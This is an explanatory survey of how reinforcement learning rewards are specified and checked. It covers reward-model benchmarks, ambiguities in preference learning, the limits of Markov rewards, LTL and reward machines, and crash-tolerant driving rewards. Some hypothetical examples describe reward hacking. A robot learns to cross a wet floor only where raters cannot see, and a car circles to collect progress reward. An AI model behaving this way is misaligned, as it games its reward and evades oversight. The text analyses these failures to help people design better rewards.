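Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to test reward models on 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. On most of the test, the reward model must give the highest score to the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing would get 25%. The "ties" questions, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow", have several correct answers. A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one and give the correct answers similar scores.

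| | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 |
| Factuality | 84.6 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Maths | 77.6 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 81.1 | 83.7 |

The first column is the best overall result in their paper. The other two are general-purpose models from 2025 acting as judges, so the table does not show how well newer ones would do. Scores are lowest on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. A short program can check that rule perfectly, so there is little reason to use a reward model for it. Averages from other papers may not be comparable, because some, including *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), leave out the ties questions.

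A reward model's accuracy depends heavily on the test. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), models score close to the maximum on the original RewardBench. On RM-Bench, which tests whether stylistic differences mislead a reward model, the best average in *Patterning in Practice* (2026) is 96.0%. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single Skywork model scored 82.6% on RM-Bench, 78.2% on RewardBench 2 and 73.4% on JudgeBench, which tests factual and logical correctness. The same model scored 70.6% on a set of real human preferences, although raters also disagree with each other.

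A more accurate reward model doesn't necessarily train a better policy. In 2024, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that among the top models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies. Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 is a better guide, especially for choosing the best of several finished answers. But they also found that training can go much worse if the reward model and the policy come from different model families.

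Wang and colleagues trained the same starting model with three reward models. All three raised its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 59.4 to between 71.5 and 74.8. The reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score gave the smallest gain. The improvement was small on a harder test, Arena-Hard v2, where the trained models scored at most 2.0, up from 1.0.

Raychev and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a larger experiment. Judges that reasoned before choosing were more accurate than judges that answered immediately, at every size tested. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, training with the immediate judge produced a better policy. With judges and policies of 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the immediate judge peaked at a rating of 961. The one trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end of training. These ratings come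 from the large judge trained on Reddit votes, not from people, and the two kinds of judge were also trained with different methods. The result is still a good reason to test a reward model by training a policy with it.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Many reward functions fit the same comparisons, and collecting more comparisons does not always narrow them down. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which ambiguities remain even with unlimited data. For example, comparisons of complete runs can't reveal potential-based shaping if every run starts with the same potential, but such shaping is harmless.

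A constant added to the reward at every step can be harmful. When raters compare clips of equal length, the constant cancels, so their comparisons can't show whether it is there. If the coffee robot's reward model adds 0.1 to every step and γ = 0.99, delivery by the dry route, which ends the run, is worth 0.83 + 1.82 = 2.65. Standing still forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, so the optimal policy never delivers the coffee. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem because they had removed early endings from their tasks, so every policy collected the constant equally often.

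In language models, the undetermined constant can differ from one prompt to the next. GRPO subtracts the average score for each prompt, so the constant does not affect training. But an engineer can't conclude that a poem with a score of 5 is better than an email with a score of 3.

Perfectly consistent raters still reveal only the order of the outcomes, not the distances between them. Suppose such a rater prefers a quick delivery to a slow one, a slow delivery to none, and no delivery to a robot on the wet floor. A reward of 1 for delivery and a penalty K for the wet floor fits all these choices, whether K is 1 or 2. But with γ = 0.9, the optimal policy switches from the short route to the dry route at a K of about 1.4, so it takes the short route if K is 1 and the dry route if K is 2. Unlimited, error-free comparisons of single runs would therefore not settle which route the robot should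 take.

Raters who make mistakes can provide more information than raters who don't. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they disagree more often when two outcomes are close in value, so the difference in value can be inferred from how often they disagree. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends on raters making errors in exactly the way the formula assumes, which real people are unlikely to do. A more direct approach is to ask about gambles, such as whether the rater prefers a guaranteed delivery in 20 steps or a delivery in 8 steps with a 30% risk of the wet floor. Skalse and colleagues prove that enough such choices determine the reward except for its scale, harmless shaping and the rewards for steps that can never occur in a run.

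Those last rewards matter if the robot moves to another building. If the old building had no stairs, no comparison could have shown what the raters think of stairs, so the score for stairs depends on how the neural network happens to generalise.

A reward learned from an expert's behaviour can also be wrong in a new environment. Suppose the true reward for a step is −1 if the floor is wet and 0 if it is dry, and the floor is wet with probability 0.3. A reward of −0.3 in both cases has the same expected value, so the expert would behave identically under either reward. In a building where the probability is 0.9, the true expected reward is −0.9, but the learned one is still −0.3. Raters who compare a wet run with a dry one can rule out this mistake, because they would prefer the dry run and the learned reward scores the two equally.

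### Raters who make mistakes

The most serious objection is that a reward learned from human judgements can be no better than the judgements. The Atari experiments show some of this limitation. On most games, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often only as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that training may have failed on Qbert because short clips of the game are confusing to judge.

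Random mistakes are manageable. If a tenth of the coffee raters' answers became coin tosses, the dry route's share of the votes would fall from 80% to 77% and the fitted difference from 1.39 to 1.21, but the dry route would still have the higher reward. Mistakes that all the raters share are much worse, because more data only makes the reward model more confident in them. Suppose the camera shows the office door but not the corridor, where a robot can cross the wet floor and still deliver the coffee. The raters would prefer the faster run every time, and training on their approval would teach the robot to cross the wet floor where nobody can see it.

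Leike and colleagues accept that people can't directly judge every task they might want an agent to do. They propose recursive reward modelling, in which people first train agents on tasks they can judge, then use those agents to help them judge harder ones. For example, one assistant might check the floor sensors along the corridor, and another might check whether the sources cited in a long report support its claims. This could let people judge much harder tasks if each assistant's job is easier to check than the task it helps with. But an assistant's errors can enter the next reward model, and Leike and colleagues say that success is not guaranteed. The AI judges in current use are only a partial test of the idea, because during training they mostly replace human raters instead of helping them.

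## Which goals each approach can express

An approach may be unable to express some goals, however careful its designers or raters are. According to the reward hypothesis, rewards have no such limit, because maximising the expected sum of a single number can capture any goal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines this claim for Markov rewards, which depend on the current step but not on earlier ones.

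### A task that no Markov reward captures

Abel and colleagues separate the task a designer has in mind from the reward that conveys it to the agent. They define a task in one of three ways:

- a set of acceptable policies
- a ranking of policies, which can leave some pairs unranked
- a ranking of runs, such as "reach the goal safely within 30 steps, or failing that a subgoal within 20"

A ranking of policies specifies how the other policies compare with each other, as well as which one is best. In a grid with a goal and a fire, for example, "reach the goal quickly" doesn't specify whether standing still is better than walking into the fire.

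They prove that under each definition, some tasks have no Markov reward. Their example has only two states and two actions. Suppose a robot alternates between two offices, starting at either with equal probability, and delivers coffee or tea on each visit. The designer wants one office to get coffee and the other tea, and doesn't mind which gets which. Let c₁ and t₁ be the rewards for coffee and tea at office 1, and c₂ and t₂ those at office 2. With γ = 0.9, the expected discounted number of visits to each office is 5.

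| Policy | Acceptable? | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee to office 1, tea to office 2 | Yes | 5(c₁ + t₂) |
| Tea to office 1, coffee to office 2 | Yes | 5(t₁ + c₂) |
| Coffee to both | No | 5(c₁ + c₂) |
| Tea to both | No | 5(t₁ + t₂) |

For any choice of the four rewards, the returns of the two acceptable policies have the same sum as those of the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies can't both have higher returns than both unacceptable ones. The value of coffee at one office has to depend on the drink at the other, but a Markov reward depends only on the current delivery.

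A little memory solves the problem. A reward machine can track the last drink and give a reward whenever the next one differs, and a hand-written reward can store the last drink in a variable. In LTL, the designer can require that coffee is always followed by tea and tea by coffee. The designer could also pick one arrangement and reward coffee at office 1 and tea at office 2. The robot would then behave acceptably, although the reward would wrongly rank the opposite arrangement last.

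### Deciding whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward or reports that none exists. It works because a policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards. Each weight, such as the fives in the table, is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes a given action in a given state.

For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm works as follows:

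1. List the policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state and are not acceptable themselves.
2. Calculate the weights for these policies and for the acceptable ones.
3. Require all the acceptable policies to have the same return, and every policy on the list to have a return lower by at least a margin ε.
4. Use linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to find the rewards that make ε as large as possible.

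If the largest ε is above zero, those rewards capture the task. In the two-office task, the largest ε is zero, so the algorithm returns failure.

The short list in step 1 is enough because a series of single-state improvements can turn any unacceptable policy into an optimal one. If the optimal policy is acceptable, the series must pass through a policy on the list, which is already worse than every acceptable policy. This saves a lot of work, since with 10 states and 3 actions there are 59,049 deterministic policies, but only 20 differ from a given policy in one state.

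The algorithm needs the transition probabilities, and its answer can change with the environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which building the robot will work in may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward, even if the task is the same in every building.

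To see how common such failures are, they drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share that did have one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. More sets had a suitable reward under a looser test, in which acceptable policies must score higher than all others but need not tie with each other. "At least one office gets coffee" is a task of this kind, because a reward of 1 per coffee ranks coffee for both offices highest and tea for both, the only unacceptable outcome, lowest. These results show that the two-office task is not a rare exception. But people don't choose their goals at random, so the shares are little guide to how often a real designer would have a goal that no reward can express.

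### Reward machines, LTL and average rewards compared

Objectives differ in more than memory. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 formalisms, or ways of stating an objective. One formalism can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The paper considers policies that depend only on the current state, possibly with some randomness, and determines for all 289 ordered pairs of formalisms whether the first can express the second.

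The approaches form a partial order when ranked by which goals they can express. Markov rewards are near the bottom. Reward machines are above them, because a reward machine with a single state is a Markov reward. Functions that assign any number to each complete run are higher still, and can express everything that reward machines, LTL and limit-average rewards can. But none of those three can express everything that either of the others can.

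The following tasks combine their counterexamples. A robot starts in a hall. At each step it can wait or leave through a door, and once it leaves it can't come back. Nothing else in the building is random.

| Ranking wanted | Reward machine | LTL | Limit average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three doors lead to the same dock. Green is better than blue, and blue is better than red. | Yes | No | No |
| A dry door and a wet door lead to the same dock. The robot should leave by the dry door eventually. | No | Yes | No |
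| Two doors lead to different docks. Ending up in dock A is better than dock B, which is better than staying in the hall. The delay doesn't matter. | No | No | Yes |

LTL can't rank the three coloured doors because a formula is either true or false of a run. If each policy leads to one certain run, a formula can sort the policies into two groups but can't rank all three. The limit average can't rank the doors either, because the robot stays in the same dock forever whichever door it uses, and the single step through the door doesn't affect an average over infinitely many steps.

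The reward machine fails on the dry door for a less obvious reason. Suppose the robot leaves by that door with probability α at each step. For any α above zero, the robot is certain to leave eventually, so the formula gives its policy a score of 1. It gives 0 to a robot that always waits. But a discounted return can't jump like this. With a reward of 1 for leaving and γ = 0.99, the return is 0.99 for α = 0.5 and 0.0001 for α = 0.000001, which is almost the same as the return of 0 for never leaving.

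Few people would want a robot that waits a million steps on average to score as well as one that leaves promptly. So although the reward machine can't reproduce the formula's ranking, its own ranking is better for most purposes. The problem with the limit average is easy to fix, because a reward machine can record which door the robot used and keep rewarding the robot afterwards. The translation from LTL to limit-average rewards described earlier uses memory in this way.

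### Degrees and thresholds

An LTL formula is either true or false of each run, but it can still rank policies by their chance of success, as with the two coffee routes. It can't express that arriving a minute sooner is worth a slightly bumpier ride. A numerical reward can, as long as somebody decides how much bumpiness a minute is worth. Such decisions are often difficult, and Abel and colleagues cite a remark by Littman and others about how hard it is to put a number on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

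Quantitative semantics recover some of these degrees by replacing true and false with a margin. A condition such as "distance to the puddle is more than 0.5 metres" scores the distance minus 0.5. "And" takes the smaller of two scores and "or" the larger. "Always" takes the lowest score over the run and "eventually" the highest. Suppose the robot must always stay more than 0.5 metres from the puddle and eventually come within 1 metre of the desk:

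| Run | Closest to puddle | Closest to desk | Margins | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 m | 0.2 m | 0.3 and 0.8 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.6 m | 0 m | 0.1 and 1.0 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.3 m | 0 m | −0.2 and 1.0 | −0.2 |

The score ranks all three runs, whereas the plain formula would accept A and B equally. But only the smallest margin counts, so a huge improvement at the desk can't make up for a slightly smaller gap at the puddle. The score also depends on the units. If the task also has a weight limit, a margin of 2 kilograms has no effect on run A's score, but the same margin written as 0.002 tonnes determines it. The designer therefore has to choose the scales, which involves much of the same work as choosing weights in a hand-written reward.

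Probability thresholds are hard to express with rewards. Suppose a designer wants the robot to deliver with a probability of at least 0.5 and doesn't care how far it exceeds that. Policies that succeed with probabilities 0.6 and 0.9 should then tie, and both should beat one that always fails. If a success is worth x and a failure y, the first two policies tie only when x = y, and then all three tie. Subramani and colleagues show that even an arbitrary score for each complete run can't express such a goal.

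One reply is that the goal is unreasonable because it violates independence, an axiom of expected utility theory. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option leaves the preference between them unchanged. The designer prefers a 0.6 chance of delivery to a 0.4 chance. If a coin toss decides between using the plan and a guaranteed delivery, the chances become 0.8 and 0.7, and the preference disappears. However, safety rules that set a maximum accident rate have the same form, and regulators have good reasons to write them that way. In practice, a designer can train on an ordinary reward and then compare the trained policy's success rate with the threshold.

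### The detector behind the formula

A formula about a wet floor depends on how accurately the labelling function detects when the floor is wet. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do It for HER* that most work on logical rewards treats the labelling function as a black box. They argue that this makes errors more likely, the formula harder to interpret, and work from one task harder to reuse in another.

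Their remedy is a first-order extension of LTL on finite runs, in which a formula can contain arithmetic and data instead of only true-or-false facts. In their example, a warehouse robot has to pick up a particular box before delivering it. In ordinary LTL, "has reached the right box" would be a single symbol, with separate code to decide when it is true. In the extended logic, the designer writes the condition out:

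(x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² < r² and id = "H123" and weight < 10

Here (x, y) is the robot's position, (x₀, y₀) is the box's position and r is how close the robot has to get to the box. A general-purpose solver evaluates the condition at each step. The designer can set a new task by changing the numbers in the formula. Because these numbers are visible, the algorithm can also learn from a failed run by treating it as a success at a different goal.

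The full logic allows formulas that no solver can always decide, so Olivieri and colleagues use only a more manageable part of it. Even with the extension, the result is still either true or false, and the position, identity and weight still have to come from sensors or a database that may be wrong.

No available formula over measured quantities defines a word like "helpful". A designer can write "every question is eventually followed by a helpful answer" in LTL, but the formula needs a detector for helpful answers, and people disagree about which answers are helpful. A developer could train the detector on human judgements. It would then be a reward model with a cut-off, and its mistakes would carry over to the formula. Logic would still be useful for specifying the structure around it, such as the order of events.

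### Preferences that go in circles

Human judgements can cover goals that have no formal terms, but the usual reward model reduces those judgements to one number. In the method of Christiano and colleagues, a robot's reward model scores each step separately, so, like any Markov reward, it cannot take earlier steps into account. Even if every rater preferred one coffee and one tea, the model could not learn this from the current office and drink alone. Reward models for language models mostly avoid the problem because they score the complete answer.

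Reward models learned from human feedback can't represent circular preferences if they give each answer a single score. Suppose three raters compare answers A, B and C. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No scores can reproduce these majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, although the real split is always two to one.

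Like reward models that score each answer separately, all 17 formalisms in Subramani and colleagues' comparison exclude circular preferences, in which most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This is because the comparison requires every objective to produce a consistent ranking. A judge that reads two answers together can represent circular preferences, but training still needs a number for each answer, and the winner depends on which reference answer the developer uses. If every answer is compared with A, C scores 2/3 and B scores 1/3. If every answer is compared with B, A scores highest. It is also unclear which answer an agent should give, since most raters would prefer a different one whatever it chose.

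### Raters with different criteria

Disagreement among raters causes problems even when no rater's preferences are cyclic. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or mood, or the criterion they were asked to apply. They prove that the Bradley-Terry model then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its probability of winning a comparison, averaged over all the available answers. The theorem assumes unlimited data, in which every pair is equally likely to appear, and a model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

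They illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and don't want to read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which slightly helps the majority and badly harms the students who need the money.

Suppose there are three answers: essay advice alone, essay advice with a note on the grant, and details of the grant alone. High-income students prefer them in that order. Low-income students like the combined answer best and essay advice alone least. The table gives the share of comparisons each answer wins against the other two, and the Bradley-Terry scores when 60% of users have high incomes.

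| Answer | Wins, 60% high-income | Fitted score | Wins, 80% high-income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay advice | 60% | 0 | 80% |
| Advice with a note | 70% | 0.31 | 60% |
| Grant details | 20% | −1.24 | 10% |

When 60% of users prefer the essay advice, the combined answer still gets the highest score because everyone ranks it above the grant details. If the grant details were left out of the comparison, the essay advice would win by 60% to 40%. Including the grant details, which nobody likes best, therefore changes which of the other two answers the chatbot learns to give.

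The compromise seems sensible here, but the method doesn't guarantee one. Once high-income students make up more than two thirds of users, the reward model scores essay advice highest. The comparisons also don't record how strong each group's preferences are. Suppose the note is worth 10 to a low-income student and −1 to a high-income student. With 80% high-income users, including it adds 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 on average, but the reward model still scores the answer without it higher.

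Siththaranjan and colleagues add that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the 60% case, high-income students could claim to prefer the grant details to the combined answer. The combined answer would then win only 40% of its comparisons, and the high-income students would get the essay advice they wanted.

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign that hidden context matters. On a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, the method detected the conflict without any information about it. It also helped against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Such an answer may score very high for helpfulness and very low for harmlessness. Ranking answers by the low end of the range, a cautious choice, made the reward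 model much less likely to prefer the harmful ones.

A simpler remedy is available when the context is known. The chatbot could ask about a student's finances, or the developer could train separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness. Somebody still has to decide how much each group or criterion counts. Whoever writes a formula or codes a reward by hand makes the same decision, perhaps without consulting anyone, but other people can at least read the result.

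### Which differences matter in practice

Some of the theoretical gaps don't matter in practice. One task that Abel and colleagues find inexpressible requires a preference between policies that differ only in a state the agent can never reach. Some of the positive results are just as impractical. Subramani and colleagues prove that a suitable function of an ordinary return can express any score for complete runs, but the proof encodes the entire run in one real number, which would need unlimited precision. Another result uses a separate reward function for every possible transition, which could mean 40,000 reward functions with 100 states and 4 actions. Subramani and colleagues did not study which formalisms a learner can optimise, and they suspect that the most expressive ones are intractable in general.

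Other gaps concern the complete ranking of policies, which many designers don't need. If only the best outcome matters, the formula "leave by the green door" is enough for the robot with three coloured doors. Subramani and colleagues reply that training often stops short of the best policy, so the ranking of the other policies affects what the agent learns. This is a good reason to prefer numerical rewards when partial success has value.

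The need for memory is easy to meet with a reward machine or a few lines of code. An LTL formula is either satisfied or not, which is a more serious limitation in robotics, where speed, comfort and energy all compete, and quantitative semantics only partly make up for it. In practice, the approaches differ most in which concepts they can use to state a goal. All three can express "deliver the coffee and keep off the wet floor" if a reliable sensor exists. For "give this student helpful advice", the meaning has to come from people's judgements, and the developer must decide whose judgements to collect and how to combine them.

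## How to check that a reward is the right one

A proof can show that a reward fits its specification, but a person has to judge whether the specification covers everything that matters. Advocates of formal specifications argue that a formula makes this judgment easier, because anyone who knows the symbols can read it.

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that said people can interpret temporal logic. None had asked anyone except its own authors to interpret a specification.

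### Can people read a specification?

Siu and colleagues ran the missing experiment with signal temporal logic (STL), a logic related to LTL that handles measured quantities and puts time limits on its operators. An STL formula can require, for example, that a robot come within 1 metre of a desk in the next 30 seconds.

Sixty-two participants saw a small grid on which a blue team had to capture a flag and bring it home, sometimes past red opponents that never moved. A specification next to the grid limited the plans blue could follow. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could meet it. Each person judged 30 cases and earned more money for more correct answers.

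On average they got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would score 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time could expect to score 50%.

Most participants recognised the valid specifications, but they were wrong more often than right when a specification allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants stopped after finding one winning plan, although the question was about all the plans. This mistake is especially serious in a safety check because it lets a faulty specification through.

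Expertise helped only a little. The correlation between familiarity with formal methods and the number of correct answers was 0.28, and the 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Each case was shown as a raw formula, an indented English translation or a decision tree. People preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to how well they did, so the symbols can't have been the main difficulty.

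In *STL*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to help people by making them work through examples. Their 55 participants each judged ten specifications for a simpler game as "valid" or "invalid", so guessing would score 50%. Two of the three groups had to draw paths for the robot before answering, either three winning paths for "valid" or one losing path for "invalid". For one of these groups, software also rejected any path that broke the specification.

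| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Only answered | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but drawing paths took about twice as long. The figures exclude eight people who gave up on the task.

Three winning paths are weak evidence that a specification is valid, just as three passed tests are weak evidence that a program is correct. When a specification was invalid, participants who wrongly judged it valid were more likely than the others to have drawn paths that satisfied it. They understood the rule well enough to follow it but missed the losing plans it allowed. One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot wanted to be caught and checking whether the specification would stop it.

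A model checker searches for counterexamples in this way, and running one could have answered every question in both studies, since "blue wins" has an exact definition. But Hurley and colleagues used winning as a stand-in for intentions that nobody can formalise. The studies show that reading a specification is a poor way to find out what it allows, not that specifications are useless for validation.

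It probably works better to have software find the unusual runs and people judge them. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which students and researchers decided whether a single run satisfied an LTL formula. Accuracy was higher in that study, though its participants had more training and only two answers to choose from. Hurley and colleagues suggest using the numerical margins described in the previous section to generate runs that only just satisfy a formula. A designer who saw the coffee robot pass a millimetre from a puddle might notice that the formula should require more distance.

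### Can people write one?

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) compared how people who were not AI experts write and interpret goals and rewards. A goal was a list of facts that should be true at the end, such as "the suitcase is at the door". A reward was a table of scores, each for taking an action while a fact is true. In the main study, 15 people watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot arm stacking blocks and a self-driving car, then wrote a goal and a reward to produce each behaviour. Another 15 people saw a goal or a reward and chose which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce.

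| Study | Correct with goals | Correct with rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, 15 people | 18% | 47% |
| Writing, with clearer videos, 5 people | 73% | 67% |
| Writing, with simpler scores, 15 people | 67% | 67% |
| Predicting behaviour, 15 people | 93% | 91% |

Rani and colleagues conclude that non-experts handle rewards about as well as goals. Their evidence is thin, because the samples are small and participants in the main study did much better with rewards. Most of the wrong goals in that study included facts that were true only partway through, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase". This problem largely went away when the researchers added animations that showed facts becoming false, so the interface mattered at least as much as the formalism. LTL would also have avoided the problem, because "eventually holding the suitcase" stays true of a run even after the robot puts the suitcase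 down.

In the main writing study, 87% of participants found goals easier than rewards. Participants spent 82 seconds on a goal, compared with 149 on a reward. As with the English translations in the STL experiment, what people found easier did not reliably match what they got right.

The tasks were also simple, with six or seven facts each and no element of chance. So nobody had to weigh a slow, safe route against a fast, risky one, which is the comparison the coffee reward got wrong.

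### Eight checks on driving rewards

Engineers who write rewards by hand can check them without a formal model. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive cars, and studied ten of them in detail. They developed eight sanity checks, shown here with examples:

| What to look for | Example |
|---|---|
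| Shaping that may change the task | A reward for staying near the middle of the lane |
| Preferences that people would reject | A trip that ends in a crash scores higher than staying parked |
| Too much tolerance of risk | The reward favours driving even if the car crashes often |
| Loopholes that a policy can learn | The car circles to collect a reward for progress |
| Missing outcomes | Nothing in the reward depends on passenger comfort |
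| Outcomes counted twice | Separate penalties for collisions and for repair costs |
| Tuning by trial and error | The designer adjusts weights until the policy drives well |
| An incomplete description | The paper leaves out the discount factor |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a real fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning. At least 13 of the 19 papers used shaping, including eight of the ten that Knox and colleagues studied in detail. None of those eight kept the shaping separate from the true reward or discussed whether it was safe. Three years later, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* that nine papers on driving left out comfort, and they still called for a framework to validate such rewards.

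The second check needs only two outcomes that nearly everyone would rank the same way. For example, nearly anyone would rather leave a car parked than send it on a trip that ends in a crash halfway. Knox and colleagues estimated the total reward for both, and seven of the nine rewards that allowed the calculation gave the crash the higher total. One of the seven came from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It adds 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for a collision that wrecks the car. A car that crashes halfway through a 1-kilometre trip scores about 501, while a parked car scores 0.

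A property check on individual steps could easily miss this. In his slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives an example in which a car earns 1 for each of four steps of progress and −1 for crashing on the fifth. A model checker would confirm that every crash earns a negative reward, yet the trip earns 3 in total, compared with 0 for staying put. The designer could also use the model checker to test whether any trip that ends in a crash earns more than staying parked, and it would find this one. Formal tools like those in MOVEMO check properties thoroughly, but somebody has to think of the right property to check.

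### How many crashes a reward will accept

The other two rewards ranked the parked car above the crash, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk they would accept. One of them was for a car crossing an intersection. It takes off 0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds and 10 for a collision, and pays 1 for reaching the other side. The three outcomes have these totals:

- A successful crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and earns 1 − 0.20 = 0.8.
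- Waiting until the 20-second limit takes 100 steps and earns −1.
- A crash halfway across takes 10 steps and earns −10 − 0.1 = −10.1.

If the car succeeds with probability p and otherwise crashes, driving is exactly as good as waiting when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1,

which gives p = 9.1/10.9 ≈ 0.835. The reward therefore favours driving unless the car crashes on more than about one crossing in six. A crossing is roughly 20 metres long, so this is one collision every 110 metres. The other reward accepted one every kilometre or so. Knox and colleagues estimate that a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States drives about 2,000 times as far as that between collisions.

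The calculation ignores discounting, although the policy was trained with γ = 0.99. Discounting every step changes the answer only slightly, to about one crossing in eight. The weights matter far more. The collision penalty would have to be around 180,000 instead of 10 for this reward to require driving as safe as the drunk teenager's.

The reward that defines the task doesn't have to depend on how well the current policy drives. The usual objection to such a penalty is that a car that still drives badly would learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can either start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or leave the true reward unchanged and use a milder penalty as temporary shaping, increasing the penalty as the car improves.

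### Rewards tuned to one algorithm

All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error to design their rewards. This practice is not limited to driving. According to Knox's slides, 22 of 24 reinforcement learning experts in a survey had designed their latest reward the same way.

Revising a reward after seeing how the trained policy behaves catches obvious disasters, which may be why Knox and colleagues found no car that had learned to drive in circles. But the designer tests the reward and the learning algorithm together. If the policy improves, the new reward may describe the task better, or it may only suit that algorithm and its settings.

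Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, found evidence that designers can overfit a reward to its training context, which includes the algorithm, its settings and the version of the task. Some of this evidence came from a study where they observed experts designing rewards. They used a small grid world in which an agent has to drink before it can eat. Rewards that worked best in one context could be inferior in another, so a designer who later switches to a better algorithm may get a worse policy from the same reward.

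The experts also tended to judge each combination of state and action separately, by how good it was compared with the others, although an agent maximises the total reward. Suppose a designer chooses a sensible-looking ranking: 1 for each step on which the agent is fed, 0.5 for each step on which it is hungry but not thirsty, and 0 for the rest. If an agent that keeps fetching food and water is fed on one step in ten, hungry but not thirsty on five, and thirsty on four, it averages 0.35 per step, less than the 0.5 averaged by an agent that stays by the water and never eats.

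Trial and error is more defensible when the designer keeps the true reward fixed and tunes only a separate shaping reward, because the task itself doesn't change. It is also more defensible when designers learn something about what they want from a strange policy, since they should then revise the reward to match. Systems such as Eureka automate the same loop of training and revision, so their rewards could overfit too, unless someone tests them with other algorithms.

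### Comparing a reward with people's rankings

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient turns Knox's comparison of crashing with parking into a score. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, first ask a person to rank some runs, or gambles between runs. They then rank the same items by expected return and measure how well the two rankings agree:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

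P is the number of pairs that have the same order in the person's ranking and the reward's ranking, and Q is the number that have opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for exactly opposite rankings.

In the driving example, a successful trip has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. The fourth option is a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash, so its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward therefore ranks the gamble above staying parked. A person would presumably rather stay parked than take the gamble, but would rank the other five pairs the same way as the reward. With no ties, the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

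If the designer changes the reward for a crash to −100, the gamble is worth −1 and the coefficient rises to 1. But the new reward still favours driving whenever the chance of a crash is below 1 in 11. The coefficient doesn't reflect this problem because nobody asked the person about a 5% chance. A coefficient of 1 means only that the reward agrees with the person on the pairs in the list, so a designer who wants to find faults has to include difficult pairs.

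The method doesn't need a policy, so a designer can check a reward before any training. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the result, as long as all the runs start from the same distribution of states. The method works for rewards from any source, including those derived from a formula.

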